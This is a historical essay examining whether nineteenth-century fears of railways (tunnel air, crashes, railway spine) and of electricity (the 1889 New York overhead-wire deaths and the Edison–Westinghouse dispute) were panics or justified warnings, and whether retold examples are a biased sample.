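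The remark spread within days. pbahra posted it to the discussion site Slashdot as *Technology and Moral Panic*, and one reader there added a half-remembered claim that air would rush out of any train going faster than 21 miles an hour. Techdirt and *Women and Children* (2011), a post on a blog about electronic waste, also picked up the interview. Later versions dropped the interview's tone of casual recollection. Mental Floss' *Early Trains Were Thought to Make Women's Uteruses Fly Out* relied on Bell for the claim about uteruses and added that others expected bodies to melt at high speed. A science-communication article from McGill University (2020) repeated the claim along with the figure of 50 miles an hour.

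Felton could not find a source for the speed, though the headline on his article still presents the belief as fact. The closest he found was an article in the *New England Medical Gazette* by a physician, who warned that a woman who set out by sea or rail the day before her period was due might miss it, bleed too much or too little, and suffer "some form of uterine flexion or dislocation" as an indirect result.

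This is bad medicine, and it resembles the warnings to women cyclists that Feifer collected. But the physician was worried about the timing of the journey, not its speed. He thought a sea voyage was just as dangerous, and no ship of the period came near 50 miles an hour. Nineteenth-century doctors commonly diagnosed a "displaced" uterus and blamed it on many activities, so somebody could easily have turned a remark like this into the modern story. It is unknown whether anybody did, or whether Bell had read something else.

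### Tunnels

Passengers did fear speed, but mostly they feared an accident. The politician Thomas Creevey, who rode on an early train, wrote that it was "really flying" and that he could not stop thinking that the least mishap would kill everyone instantly. Many people found tunnels worse. They were completely dark for anyone without a lamp, and in the first decades third-class passengers often rode through them in open wagons.

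The most lurid warnings about tunnels came out of a commercial contest between promoters, who proposed six rival railways from London to Brighton between 1834 and 1838. A House of Lords committee heard medical evidence about tunnels in 1836. One doctor said he would not let his patients travel on a line with a tunnel, because the damp, stagnant air would fill with fumes from the engine and vapours from the passengers, and might carry scarlet fever or smallpox. Another, Edward Griffiths, thought the cold in the tunnel near Canterbury was extremely dangerous for people in delicate health. The cold was real, but a rope pulled the trains through that tunnel, so he had no experience of a locomotive's smoke.

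John Herapath, editor of the *Railway Magazine*, ran an article headed "Tunnels ought to be avoided". Pragnell points out that Herapath was also assistant engineer to Nicholas Cundy, whose proposed route to Brighton had no tunnels. Cundy's advertisement mentioned the great loss of life in tunnels, in wording that may have been deliberately vague. No passenger had yet died in a tunnel, so the dead were construction workers.

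The reassurance came from interested parties too. In 1837 a group of medical and scientific men rode through the Primrose Hill tunnel in London, which was not yet open to through traffic, and found the air dry, pleasant and free of smell. Others approved of the tunnel at Leeds. Herapath printed the reports and called them "the best specimens of twaddle" he had seen on the subject. Railway guidebooks eagerly cited the reports. One author calculated that a train would contaminate only one part in 450 of a tunnel's air, and thought this far less harmful than the air in a crowded theatre.

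The doctors who expected smallpox were wrong, and passengers soon got used to tunnels. Smoke remained a problem for much longer. Charles Storer, an American engineer who inspected British tunnels in 1862, found that a single train climbing through Box Tunnel filled it with smoke and left it completely dark. London's Metropolitan Railway, which opened in 1863, ran steam trains underground all day. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, the Lords argued in 1883 about shafts that would discharge steam and bad air into a busy street, and in 1894 an MP was still pressing the government about foul air in the company's tunnels. Electric trains largely solved the problem in the early twentieth century.

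A stalled steam train in a badly ventilated tunnel could suffocate people. In March 1944 an overloaded goods train carrying hundreds of people stopped in a tunnel near Balvano in southern Italy, and carbon monoxide from the engines killed more than 500 of them. Victorian critics who thought that fumes in long tunnels could kill were right, though they greatly overestimated how often it would happen.

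Some people feared that tunnels would collapse, and for a time nervous travellers could avoid Box Tunnel by taking a horse-drawn carriage over the hill. In 1842 the geologist William Buckland told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the unlined parts of the tunnel would fall in as passing trains shook them. The government's inspector examined the tunnel and declared these parts "perfectly strong and safe". In 1845 rock fell there several times, including a block weighing about a ton. A mail train happened to be waiting at the tunnel mouth, and nobody on it was hurt. Another fall in 1895 brought down 700 tons and closed the line. Buckland's warning is not ridiculed in the modern lists, perhaps because it was correct.

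### Crashes and fires

On 15 September 1830, the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, William Huskisson, the MP for Liverpool and a former cabinet minister, got down from a stationary train to greet the Duke of Wellington and was run over by the locomotive *Rocket* on the other track. George Stephenson, the line's engineer, drove him to get help at about 36 miles an hour, but he died that evening. The National Railway Museum's *5 Facts You Didn't Know About the Railway* reports that some doctors in the 1830s expected speeds above 30 miles an hour to crush the lungs. It doesn't name any of them, and if any did expect this, Stephenson's drive was evidence against it.

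Huskisson's death was not typical of the line. Samuel Smiles, Stephenson's admiring biographer, claimed that it carried five million people in its first eight years and that only two died. Pragnell warns that early casualty figures may be too low, and *The Times* reported in 1839 that one company had dismissed an inspector for telling a reporter about an accident. Even so, travelling by train in the 1830s was probably safer than travelling the same distance by coach.

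Trains could, however, kill many people at once, which coaches could not. Some companies made this worse by locking passengers into their carriages, a practice that a speaker in Parliament called "pregnant with danger to vast numbers". On 8 May 1842 a crowded train was returning to Paris from a royal fête at Versailles when an axle on the leading engine snapped. The carriages behind piled onto the engine and caught fire from its coals, with the passengers locked inside. At least 50 people died, including the explorer Jules Dumont d'Urville and his wife and son.

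France stopped locking passengers in. In Britain the clergyman and wit Sydney Smith, who had been attacking the Great Western Railway for the same practice, wrote to the newspapers that the companies would draw up careful rules as soon as somebody of high rank burned to death. The accident also led engineers, including William Rankine, to study why axles that had run safely for years suddenly broke. This was early work on metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads.

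Tunnels turned out to be dangerous mainly because trains ran into each other there. Pragnell lists 63 incidents in British tunnels between 1839 and 1870, 14 of which were fatal. The three worst killed 37 people in total. In 1851, trains carrying about 1,600 people from Chester races collided in Sutton Tunnel in Cheshire, where there were no signals to protect them, and nine people died.

A worse accident happened on 25 August 1861 in Clayton Tunnel, on the line to Brighton. In 1836 a doctor had warned the Lords against this route because of the air. Three trains left Brighton within minutes of one another. A signal failed to turn to danger behind the first train, and the second passed it. The signalman waved a red flag but was unsure whether the driver had seen it, so he telegraphed his colleague at the far end to ask whether the tunnel was clear. His colleague had just seen the first train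 leave and answered that it was. The signalman thought he meant the second train and let the third one in. But the driver of the second had seen the flag and was backing out. The collision killed 23 people and injured 176.

By the 1870s the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, was recording casualties in detail. In 1874, one of the worst years, railways killed about 1,400 people in the United Kingdom. Fewer than 90 of them were passengers killed in accidents to trains. Other passengers fell from trains or platforms, and many of the dead were trespassers or people on level crossings. Nearly 800 were railway workers, killed while coupling wagons, crossing lines or working on the track.

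The construction workers, or navvies, were in even more danger. At the first Woodhead tunnel through the Pennines, finished in 1845, 32 men died. The reformer Edwin Chadwick calculated that a larger share of the workforce died there than of Wellington's soldiers in four of his major battles. Stories about railway fears are nearly always about timid passengers, who were in the least danger.

### The Lancet inquiry and railway spine

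Doctors took a serious interest in the health of railway travellers from around 1860. *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling*, an article in Scientific American, mentions a suspicion that express speeds harmed the mind, and describes a paper that a Dr Smith read to the Royal Society on how travelling affected the body. This suspicion is the closest genuine parallel to the Bavarian legend, but it led someone to take measurements.

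In early 1862 *The Lancet* published its own commission's findings in instalments. *The Influence of Railway Travelling on Public Health*, which appeared on 1 February, dealt with congestion of the brain. The journal wrote that accidents had lately become so frequent that travel was "almost insupportable to persons of nervous temperament", who spent the journey imagining what might go wrong. Months earlier, the Clayton collision had killed more passengers than any previous British railway accident.

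The critic George Henry Lewes answered the report in an essay, summarised in SciPer's *Effect of Railways on Health*. He observed that people used statistics to prove both that railway travel was terribly harmful and that it was harmless. He thought railway accidents were insignificant compared with those of the coaching days, and did not consider train travel very hazardous. But he accepted that commuters suffered from draughts, dust, noise and dizziness, and cited a doctor who blamed headaches on reading on trains. He also doubted that living in Brighton's healthy air made up for commuting from there every day. Both sides of this argument sound quite reasonable.

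A more bitter dispute followed over passengers who walked away from a crash and became ill later. In June 1865 a train came off a bridge at Staplehurst in Kent, killing ten people. Charles Dickens was on board and was unhurt, but afterwards he felt faint and anxious when he travelled, and he never fully recovered. The following year John Erichsen, a surgeon at University College Hospital in London, published a book on such cases. He argued that a violent jolt could shake the spinal cord without breaking the spine, and that slow inflammation then caused the symptoms. People called the condition railway spine.

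Davidson, in *Herbert William Page and the railway spine controversy*, presents *The Lancet*'s commission as a response to public alarm created by Erichsen and the court cases. Erichsen can't have contributed to that alarm, because his book appeared four years after the commission's report. Passengers were already anxious and suing before he offered a theory.

Juries made large awards to injured passengers, often on the theory that they had damaged their spinal cords, and doctors testified for both sides. Herbert Page, a surgeon employed by the Great Western and the London and North Western railways, became the companies' most effective expert witness. In a prize-winning essay of 1881 and a book of 1883, he argued that most of these patients had nothing wrong with their spinal cords. He attributed their sleeplessness, palpitations, jumpiness, poor concentration and dread to fright, and called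 the condition general nervous shock. He argued that some also had strained muscles, and that worry about their future and their compensation worsened their symptoms.

Page's conclusion suited his employers, since a jury might pay less for fright than for a diseased spine. That is a reason to check his argument, but it has held up well. Erichsen eventually accepted that the mind played a part, and Davidson thinks Page's description resembles the modern diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. Hörnemann, a historian at a German railway museum, raises a similar doubt about a company doctor who reported that railwaymen were mostly in excellent health and gaining weight, and that report has had no such confirmation.

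In Germany, compensation laws drew doctors into the same argument. Brunner's *Trauma in Court* describes how they came to count the law itself among the causes of their patients' symptoms. Some claimants no doubt exaggerated, but Dickens was not suing for a damaged spine, and he feared trains until he died. The passengers were right that crashes could cause lasting illness in people with no visible wound, though Erichsen was wrong about how. Page won the medical argument by showing that the harm was of a different kind, without showing that there was none.

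### Inspection, signals and brakes

Parliament began to regulate railway safety in 1840. A new law let the Board of Trade appoint inspectors to examine lines before they opened, and required companies to report accidents that caused serious injury. From 1842 the Board could postpone the opening of an unsafe line. The inspectors, officers of the Royal Engineers, investigated crashes and published their findings, but for decades they could only recommend improvements to lines already open.

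Other laws followed particular deaths. After the casualties at Woodhead and elsewhere, Chadwick campaigned for companies to pay for the harm they caused, and an act of 1846 allowed the families of people killed through negligence to sue. Passengers also worried about being shut in a compartment with no way to call for help. Peter Lecount, a railway official, wrote in 1839 that a passenger who fell ill could shout in vain until he died. In 1864 a man robbed and murdered a banker named Thomas Briggs in a first-class compartment in London, and four years later Parliament required longer-distance trains to have a way for passengers to alert the crew.

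The inspectors kept recommending three changes to prevent collisions:

1. *Block working.* On many lines, signalmen let a train go a fixed number of minutes after the one before, so a train that broke down was at the mercy of the next. Under block working, signalmen divide the line into sections and use the telegraph to make sure that a section is empty before they let a train into it.
2. *Interlocking.* A mechanism connects the levers for signals and points so that a signalman cannot clear a train onto a route that is set against it or that another train is about to cross.
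3. *Continuous automatic brakes.* The driver can apply brakes on every carriage, and if the train comes apart, the brakes go on by themselves.

Many companies objected to the cost, and some argued that signalmen and drivers would become careless if they relied on machinery. That second objection had some basis, since the telegraph had contributed to the misunderstanding at Clayton. Acts in the 1870s made companies report how far they had adopted the new methods, which embarrassed the slowest. Large companies fitted many of their main lines before anyone forced them to.

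On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying more than 900 people, many of them Sunday-school children, left Armagh in the north of Ireland for the seaside. Staff had locked the carriage doors. The engine stalled near the top of a steep climb, and the crew decided to take the front carriages on and come back for the rest. The train had continuous brakes, but of a type that released when the crew uncoupled the carriages, so only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels held the rear carriages. As the engine started, the front carriages rolled back slightly and nudged the rear ones, which ran down the hill and hit the next train, which staff had sent out after the usual interval. About 80 people died and around 260 were injured.

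Automatic brakes would have held the runaway carriages, and block working would have kept the following train out of their way. Less than three months after the accident, Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act, which gave the Board of Trade power to compel companies to adopt block working, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines.

In the fifteen years before Armagh, train accidents killed roughly 25 to 30 passengers a year in the United Kingdom. In the 1890s the average was about half that, although people made many more journeys, and in 1901 no passenger died in a train accident. The law doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the risk was already falling as companies adopted the new equipment, and a single disaster can change a decade's average. But the inspectors had explained in advance how such collisions would happen, and the equipment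 they asked for was designed to prevent them, so it probably made a real difference.

Workers benefited more slowly. Around 1900, at least about 500 still died each year, though the workforce had roughly doubled since the early 1870s, so each worker's risk had fallen considerably. Parliament passed a separate act to protect them in 1900. The new rules also did not eliminate human error. In 1915 two signalmen at Quintinshill in Scotland forgot a train standing in front of their signal box, and the collision and fire killed more than 200 people, mostly soldiers. Safety continued to improve over the next century, and no passenger died in a train accident on Britain's main lines from early 2007 until August 2020.

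### The four questions

The three famous warnings have no known contemporary source. Since nobody knows who gave them, there is no way to tell how typical they were, and they should not count as evidence that people used to panic about harmless technology. The article in the *New England Medical Gazette* and the doctors' statements to the Lords about tunnels are real sources, and they are better evidence that doctors could be foolish about trains.

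Some of the documented critics were engineers and promoters with a competing route to sell. Others, such as Buckland and the government inspectors, were well qualified and had little to gain. A few ordinary travellers recorded their terror, but passenger numbers rose every year, so most people either did not share it or decided a fast journey was worth the fear.

People most consistently feared being helpless in a crash, foul air and rock falls in tunnels, and strain on the nerves. The claim that tunnel air would spread smallpox was a false alarm. The strain on the nerves was mostly minor, except for survivors of accidents, who could be ill for years. Rock fell in Box Tunnel much as Buckland had predicted, but no passengers were hurt.

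Crashes killed people throughout the nineteenth century, and society accepted those deaths in return for cheap and fast travel. Later passengers were much safer, partly because people acted on warnings. But companies and Parliament usually acted only after a disaster. Inspectors had been recommending better signals and brakes for years before children died in the crash at Armagh.

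## Electricity: the New York wire deaths and the fear of electric light

The drawing that people most often share to mock old fears of technology is probably *An Unrestrained Demon*, the cover of the American humour magazine *Judge* for 26 October 1889. A monster sits like a spider in a web of overhead wires, a dead man hangs in the web, and people in the street below collapse or run away. Unlike the three famous warnings about trains, the drawing has a known source.

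In recent years people have used the cartoon to ridicule opponents of 5G mobile networks. According to That's Nonsense's fact-checking article *Does image show anti-electricity cartoon from 1889/1890?*, the drawing is genuine, but the comparison may be unfair to the people of 1889 because electric wires were killing people at the time. The man in the web is probably John Feeks, who had died in New York fifteen days earlier.

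### The death of John Feeks

Feeks was a telegraph lineman for Western Union. At lunchtime on 11 October 1889 he was working high above a busy street near the city's government offices, among telegraph wires that were supposed to carry only low voltages. He grabbed one that had touched a high-voltage lighting line many blocks away. The current entered through his bare right hand and left through the steel studs on his left boot. He died almost at once, but his body hung in the wires for most of an hour, burning and sparking, while thousands of people watched. The historian Jill Jonnes (2004) recounts in *New York City's First Blackout* that a *New York Times* reporter saw "blue flames" coming from his mouth and nostrils.

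The *Evening World* reported Feeks's death in a late edition the same day. h2g2's *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks* (2023), an article in a community-written encyclopedia, describes people who became afraid to touch doorbells, keys and telephones. A key was unlikely to kill anyone, but Feeks, who knew far more about wires than most people, had died from touching one that should have been safe.

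The alarm lasted for months. *The Electric Scare in New York*, published in New Zealand's Te Aroha News in February 1890, described a streetcar that had stripped the insulation off a wire. The shock threw the driver into the street, the horses bolted, and the metalwork flashed from the wheels to the roof. The writer thought such details added to the alarm because they seemed to bring death into anyone's daily life.

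### The fight over the wires

New York's first electric street lights were arc lamps, which made a very bright light by sending a current across a gap between two carbon rods. Their circuits ran on thousands of volts. By 1886 the city had more than 1,500 of these lamps, according to the City University of New York. Thomas Edison put the low-voltage wires for his indoor bulbs underground, but his competitors hung their wires from poles because it was much cheaper. Companies rarely shared poles, and the lighting wires ran among wires for telegraphs, telephones, stock tickers and burglar alarms. Defunct companies had abandoned about a third of all the wires. One electrician thought the insulation on the lighting wires was worth about as much as a rag covered in molasses.

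The city had known for years that overhead high-voltage lines were dangerous. Chicago and most European cities already made companies bury them. New York's government tried to do the same from 1884, but businessmen kept blocking it with court injunctions. One of them was Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, so Feeks's employer had helped to keep up the wires that killed him. The United States Illuminating Company told a court that its lines were perfectly safe. In April 1888 a broken telegraph wire that had touched one of those lines killed a 15-year-old pedlar. A newspaper said it was almost a pity the victim had not been a millionaire, because then the city might have buried the wires.

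Many of the city's aldermen saw Feeks die. Mayor Hugh Grant rejected the electric companies' assurances, saying that "we get news of all who touch them through the coroners office". He ordered the companies to shut off their high-voltage arc lights, and on the evening of 14 October more than a thousand lamps went dark. After two months of legal battles, a court let the city go ahead, and workmen cut down more than a million feet of wire. The city had built few of the underground conduits that were supposed to replace the poles, so many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter.

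### How many people died

The most detailed list of victims comes from Harold Brown, an electrical engineer who was campaigning against alternating current, which had killed Feeks. In a letter to Edison of 22 October 1889, Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He thought these were little more than half of the total, because companies had hushed up accidents. He enclosed a list of 18 cases from across the country. Most of the victims were linemen and other workers, but they also included two clerks, two fruit sellers and a child in Wichita, Kansas, who was killed by a dangling wire. Six of the deaths happened in New York within five weeks, and the last was Feeks's.

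Brown wanted the number of deaths to look high, and he exaggerated it. He blamed Westinghouse, the leading seller of alternating current, for 30 deaths, but the trade journal *Electrical Engineer* investigated and could attribute at most two to Westinghouse installations. The evidence for the deaths in New York does not depend on Brown, however. Feifer, in *Pessimists Archive Podcast Ep 11 Electricity*, cites reports that electric current killed 17 New Yorkers between May 1887 and September 1889, before Feeks died.

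Some newspapers exaggerated more than Brown did. In October 1889 the Worcester Spy put the toll at two or three men a week, or more than a hundred a year, while even double Brown's figure for 1888 is only 84.

George Westinghouse replied that in one year streetcars and gas lighting had killed 87 people, while electricity had killed five. He was right that New Yorkers accepted much larger dangers with less fuss. But streetcars and gas had been part of ordinary life for decades, whereas the electric lighting companies were still expanding and their insulation was aging, so deaths from electricity could easily have multiplied.

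### Why the street wires were so dangerous

An electric shock harms by driving current through the body, and for a given resistance the current is proportional to the voltage. Someone with wet hands might have a resistance of about 1,000 ohms. Edison's 110 volts would drive about a tenth of an ampere through that person, which is painful and occasionally fatal. At 2,000 volts the current would be about 2 amperes, and a voltage that high lowers the resistance further by breaking down the skin. High voltage also gets through cracked insulation more easily, so a lighting wire could make a neighbouring telegraph wire deadly.

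Alternating current adds to the danger because it reverses direction many times a second. At the frequencies that power companies use, this makes the muscles clench, so a person who grasps a wire may be unable to let go. It also takes much less alternating than direct current to disrupt the heart's rhythm.

Companies used high voltages to save money. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so at ten times the voltage a wire can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current. The heat lost in the wire is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to a hundredth. Companies could therefore use thinner copper wire and build power stations farther away, on cheap land. With alternating current, a device called a transformer could also lower the voltage before it reached the customer's lamps. Westinghouse's system used a lower voltage than Edison's inside the house, but a far higher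 one in the street.

High-voltage direct current was deadly too, and many arc lamps ran on it. Brown counted 71 deaths from electric lighting in 1886–88 alone. In a letter of 7 November 1889 he blamed high-voltage alternating current for 40 deaths in all. If his figures are roughly right, other kinds of current killed at least as many people. But alternating current had been sold in America only since 1886, so it had killed people at a faster rate.

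### Edison, Brown and Westinghouse

Edison had a commercial reason to want people to fear high-voltage wires. His company sold low-voltage direct current, which could reach customers only within about a mile of a power station. Westinghouse's alternating current could serve a much larger area from one station, and Edison's salesmen kept losing contracts to cheaper alternating-current systems. In February 1888 Edison's company issued a pamphlet called *A Warning*. According to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, one appendix listed everyone accidentally killed by alternating current.

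Brown joined the campaign that June with a letter to the *New York Post*. He wanted the city to limit alternating current to 300 volts. He soon had the use of Edison's laboratory and one of Edison's assistants. In July he shocked a caged dog with up to 1,000 volts of direct current, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. Audience members shouted for him to stop. Critics objected that the first shocks had weakened the dog, so four days later he killed three more with alternating current alone. The New York Sun's *Electric Death for Dogs* reported that five seconds of current of ordinary strength killed even the strongest dogs.

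In December Brown killed four calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory. That month Westinghouse complained in a letter to the *New York Post* that such reports could injure the public and also "very extensive vested interests", presumably his own. Brown answered Westinghouse's criticism by challenging him to a duel, which Westinghouse declined. Each man would have taken shocks from the current he favoured, rising by 50 volts at a time, until one of them gave up.

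Brown also had a contract to supply the generators for New York State's first electric chair, and he made sure they were Westinghouse machines. In August 1889 the *Sun* published letters stolen from his office, which showed that Edison's company had paid him $5,000 towards the generators and that Edison had helped to coach him before he testified about electrocution. The scandal should have ended Brown's credibility as an expert, but then Feeks died, and within days reporters were following Brown around New York as he measured current leaking from the wires.

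Edison wrote about the danger himself after Feeks's death. Lloyd Bryce, the editor of the *North American Review*, telegraphed him three days later to ask for three or four hundred words on how to avoid it, according to Edison's reply to Bryce. Edison's *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889) ran to ten pages and made four main claims:

1. Direct current at up to 200 volts is harmless. High-voltage current of any kind can kill, and alternating current kills instantly.
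2. Burying the wires would increase the danger. Underground insulation would fail, and the current would leak through telephone and low-voltage wires into homes and shops. Nobody would make a nitroglycerine factory safe, Edison wrote, by putting it underground.
3. The city should limit direct current to 600 or 700 volts and have inspectors enforce the limit, as it already did for the pressure in steam boilers.
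4. Ideally, the law would ban alternating current altogether, since companies used it only to save money on copper and land.

The first claim was mostly right, though 200 volts is not harmless. The third was a sensible idea with too low a limit. The second and fourth were bad advice that suited Edison's business. A ban would have removed his main competitor and left cities with a power station every mile or so. Brown reported that the city's Health Department had recommended a limit of 260 volts on alternating current, which would have made it almost useless for carrying power over a distance.

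According to Wilmington News' *Death in the Wires*, Mayor Grant told the press that no insulation could make a high-voltage wire safe, and Edison agreed. Grant wanted to move the wires away from people, whereas Edison wanted to stop using high voltage.

Edison probably believed much of what he wrote. In November 1886, before any public campaign, he predicted in a private letter that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. In his article he promised that his company would never offer alternating current with his consent. But on 30 October 1889 he wrote to a colleague calling for an alternating system as close as possible to Westinghouse's, and described this as company policy. He may have been writing sarcastically, or stating a policy he disliked.

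Elihu Thomson is a better witness because he was chief engineer of Thomson-Houston, which sold alternating current itself, and had nothing to gain by disparaging it. He still thought it too dangerous for private homes, and persuaded the company to hold back until it had a safer transformer. People who dismissed the whole alarm as Edison's propaganda would have missed Thomson's warning.

Westinghouse managed publicity too. In October 1889 he hired a Pittsburgh newspaperman, Ernest Heinrichs, to place favourable facts with other reporters. Westinghouse claimed in his reply in the *North American Review* that alternating current had never killed anyone at home. In 1895 Franklin Pope, an electrical engineer who had once been Edison's business partner, died in his cellar, where a transformer was connected to a 2,100-volt supply. *Death of Franklin Leonard Pope*, a trade-journal report, explains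 that the original underground cable had failed twice in thunderstorms and that overhead wires had replaced it. Edison had warned about high voltage in houses and failing underground insulation.

### What New Yorkers were afraid of

When Andrew Ng praised Pessimists Archive, the first past fear he mentioned was the fear of electricity. But on the archive's own podcast, Feifer came to doubt that people had feared it much. He began the episode by asking why they had, and Adam Allerhand, who had written a history of electric lighting, told him that they had not. Feifer concluded that people "feared what they saw with their own eyes", the high-voltage wires in the street, and that they had good reason to. This is a concession, since he usually argues that such fears were foolish.

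Jonnes, whom Feifer also interviewed, adds that electric light replaced gas light, which was worse. If a gas flame blew out unnoticed, the escaping gas could kill people in their beds. Most people also saw electric light in hotels, offices and streets long before they had it at home. Jonnes describes New Yorkers in the 1880s as proud of their dazzling avenues.

A few people turned against the technology. A *New York Tribune* columnist thought going back to gaslight would be far better than risking lives. But the same columnist accused the companies of caring only about money, and the public mainly demanded that they bury the wires. *Judge* ran another cartoon in 1889, by Grant Hamilton, whose title mentions an "appliance for the prevention of accidents by electric wires". Cabinet's *Introductory Image* (2006) reproduces it. The title suggests the magazine was complaining about accidents,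 although nobody knows what the unnamed artist of the monster cartoon intended.

Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) treats the New York episode as "technophobia". It sets Feeks's death beside the fear of Padron Cipolla, a villager in a novel by Giovanni Verga, that telegraph wires cause drought. Cipolla's theory was false, and the two fears have little in common except that both involved wires. Technology's Stories' *A Mighty Cobweb* describes how people in Britain also objected to overhead wires because they were ugly, and how Parliament set up a select committee in 1885. That objection was a matter of taste rather than a prediction.

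### Chickens, switches and predators

The best evidence of fear of electric light itself comes from Wabash, Indiana, a town of about 3,000 people that installed four arc lamps in 1880. Feifer found a letter to the local paper arguing that chickens never sleep in daylight, so every fowl in town would soon die of exhaustion. Others worried that the corn would grow to twice its normal size and farmers would need saws to harvest it. One old man who saw the glow from the edge of town reportedly told his wife to get down on her knees because the world was ending. The chicken letter may well have been a joke. If it was serious, it was a false alarm that the town could check within weeks.

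President Benjamin Harrison's household is often said to have refused to touch the light switches in the White House. The story has a named witness, Irwin "Ike" Hoover, who came to wire the building in 1891 and stayed for 42 years, eventually as chief usher. In memoirs published in 1934, he recalled that the Harrisons were afraid of getting a shock, so he turned on the lights in the public rooms in the evening and left them on until he came back the next morning. Hoover was there, but the story makes a good anecdote for an electrician, and he was recalling events from about forty years earlier.

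If his memory was accurate, the family were too cautious, because the house used low voltages and a switch was unlikely to kill anyone. But they began living with electric light less than two years after Feeks died and about a year after the state of New York botched its first electrocution. Early switches and wiring were also much cruder than modern ones and could well give someone a shock. The family avoided the switches but left the lights on all night, so they were not afraid of electric light itself.

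The claim about predators has no such witness. In the 2011 interview that also started the story about flying uteruses, Genevieve Bell said that Americans had resisted electric light because it would show predators that women and children were at home. The passage that pbahra quoted mentions no person, newspaper or date. Somebody may have written this, but the argument is odd, since gas and oil lamps had been lighting windows for decades and curtains hid any kind of light equally well. Feifer notes that when cities first discussed street lighting, people saw it as making the streets safer. Until someone finds a document from the period, the story is not evidence of what people feared.

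Feifer also corrects the story that Edison electrocuted an elephant to discredit alternating current. A Coney Island amusement park killed the elephant, Topsy, in 1903, more than a decade after Edison had left the electricity business. A film company with his name recorded the killing, but he was not involved.

### Insurers, codes and later deaths

Cutting down the wires solved the problem only in the streets of New York. In April 1894 two Bell Telephone linemen died in Philadelphia when they touched an electric-light wire, according to the Ann Arbor Register's *Death From A Live Wire*. Two years later Henry Miller, the first president of the linemen's union, died after a shock knocked him off a pole.

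Inside buildings, the main danger was fire. Insurance companies had to pay for the damage, so they had a commercial interest in safety, and New York's fire insurers issued rules for electric wiring as early as 1881. Histories often repeat that 23 of the first 65 New England textile mills to install electric light soon had fires, which would be a very high rate even if the figure is only roughly right.

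In 1893 insurers sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. He later set up a laboratory to test electrical products for them, which became Underwriters Laboratories. By 1895 American electricians had to choose among five sets of wiring rules. Engineers, insurers and manufacturers met in 1896 to combine them, and sent a draft to about 1,200 people for comment. They published the result in 1897 as the National Electrical Code. It had no legal force by itself, but insurers could insist on it and cities could write it into law.

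The code did not prevent every disaster. In 1903 sparks from an arc lamp set fire to a curtain at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago, and about 600 people died, many of them because exits were locked or hard to find. But going back to gas would not have ended theatre fires, since a gas flame had set fire to the scenery at a Brooklyn theatre in 1876, killing nearly 300.

Electricity killed many more Americans after 1889 than before, as one would expect once almost everyone used it. Accidental electric shocks killed about a thousand people a year by the middle of the twentieth century and around 1,200 a year in the mid-1970s. Deaths have since fallen to a few hundred a year, although the population has grown by more than half and uses about twice as much electricity. One reason is probably a device that cuts off the supply within a fraction of a second if current leaks to earth, for instance through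 a person's body. The electrical code began to require these devices in some places in the 1970s.

Brown's count for 1888 comes to about 0.7 deaths from electric shock per million Americans, or slightly over one if he missed as many as he thought. In the mid-1970s the rate was between five and six per million. Today it is about one, roughly the same as in 1888, when hardly anyone had electricity at home.

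Electrical fires are harder to count because investigators often have to guess the cause. Electrical faults played a part in roughly 75,000 American home fires in 1980 and in fewer than 50,000 a year in the 2010s. The fires in the 2010s killed 400 to 500 people a year, somewhat more than electric shocks did.

Countries with poorer wiring and weaker enforcement still have far more deaths. India records more than 10,000 fatal electric shocks a year, or roughly eight per million people. Some of the difference comes from monsoon floods and the number of people who work outdoors, but much of it comes from bare or sagging lines and missing safety switches.

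Burying the wires did not eliminate the danger in New York either. In January 2004 a woman walking her dog in the East Village was electrocuted. Electrical Review's *Big Apple a live wire* (2004) reported that Con Edison, the company descended from Edison's, had inspected 100,000 street-lighting columns and found stray voltage on 157. A local campaigner had been complaining about exposed wiring for years. Edison had warned that burying the wires would move the deaths to manholes and houses. This happened occasionally, but much less than he expected.

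### The four questions

The wire deaths are very well documented in sources from the time, including newspapers, private letters and the drawing itself. The Harrison story comes only from one man's recollection much later, and the predator story has no known source from that period.

Fear of the overhead wires was common in New York in the autumn of 1889, and the mayor, the newspapers and some leading engineers shared it. Hostility to electric light in general was rare. Edison and Brown spread alarm about alternating current for commercial reasons, but the deaths were real, and people kept buying alternating current.

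Most people feared being killed by badly insulated wires over the street, and blamed the companies that hung them there. Edison made the broader prediction that no method of installation could make high-voltage current safe.

The popular fear of overhead wires was correct. They killed linemen and passers-by, and burying them probably prevented more deaths. Edison's warning that buried wires would be more dangerous was mostly a false alarm, since New York buried its wires and the many deaths he expected did not follow. Electric shocks and fires kept killing people as electricity spread. Society accepted those deaths in return for light and power, and used inspection and better equipment to reduce them.

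## Whether the famous stories are a fair sample of past warnings

Modern readers know about the monster in the wires and the doctors of Bavaria because people chose to retell those stories and not others. This can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter a sample. A list of old fears can therefore be misleading even when every story on it is true.

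People repeat funny stories about past warnings more than other ones. They still tell the story that early train travel was feared to make women's uteruses fly out of their bodies, which nobody can trace to a source, while William Buckland's correct warning about loose rock in Box Tunnel interests mainly railway historians. Warnings that proved wrong tend to be funnier, so a collection chosen for humour will overrepresent mistakes.

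The famous stories also leave out technologies that people banned or abandoned, such as the radium-laced bottled water that Americans could buy in the 1920s, because collectors such as Feifer look at innovations that people now take for granted.

Someone who looks up past panics will find very few warnings that were right, because people usually don't call a warning a panic once it has come true. Writers discuss asbestos in histories of industrial disease, and thalidomide, a sedative that deformed thousands of babies around 1960, in histories of medicine.

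Retellings also present one outspoken critic's view as the whole public's. Filippo de Strata's request for a ban on printing was unusual, but it is retold as "people feared the printing press," as if his whole society had made the mistake. Almost every new technology has at least one bitter opponent, so anyone who counts lone critics can find a false alarm about nearly any technology.

Finally, a warning that leads people to prevent a harm looks like a false alarm afterward. Passengers on trains with automatic brakes and families in houses with sound wiring had little reason to remember the people who had demanded these protections.

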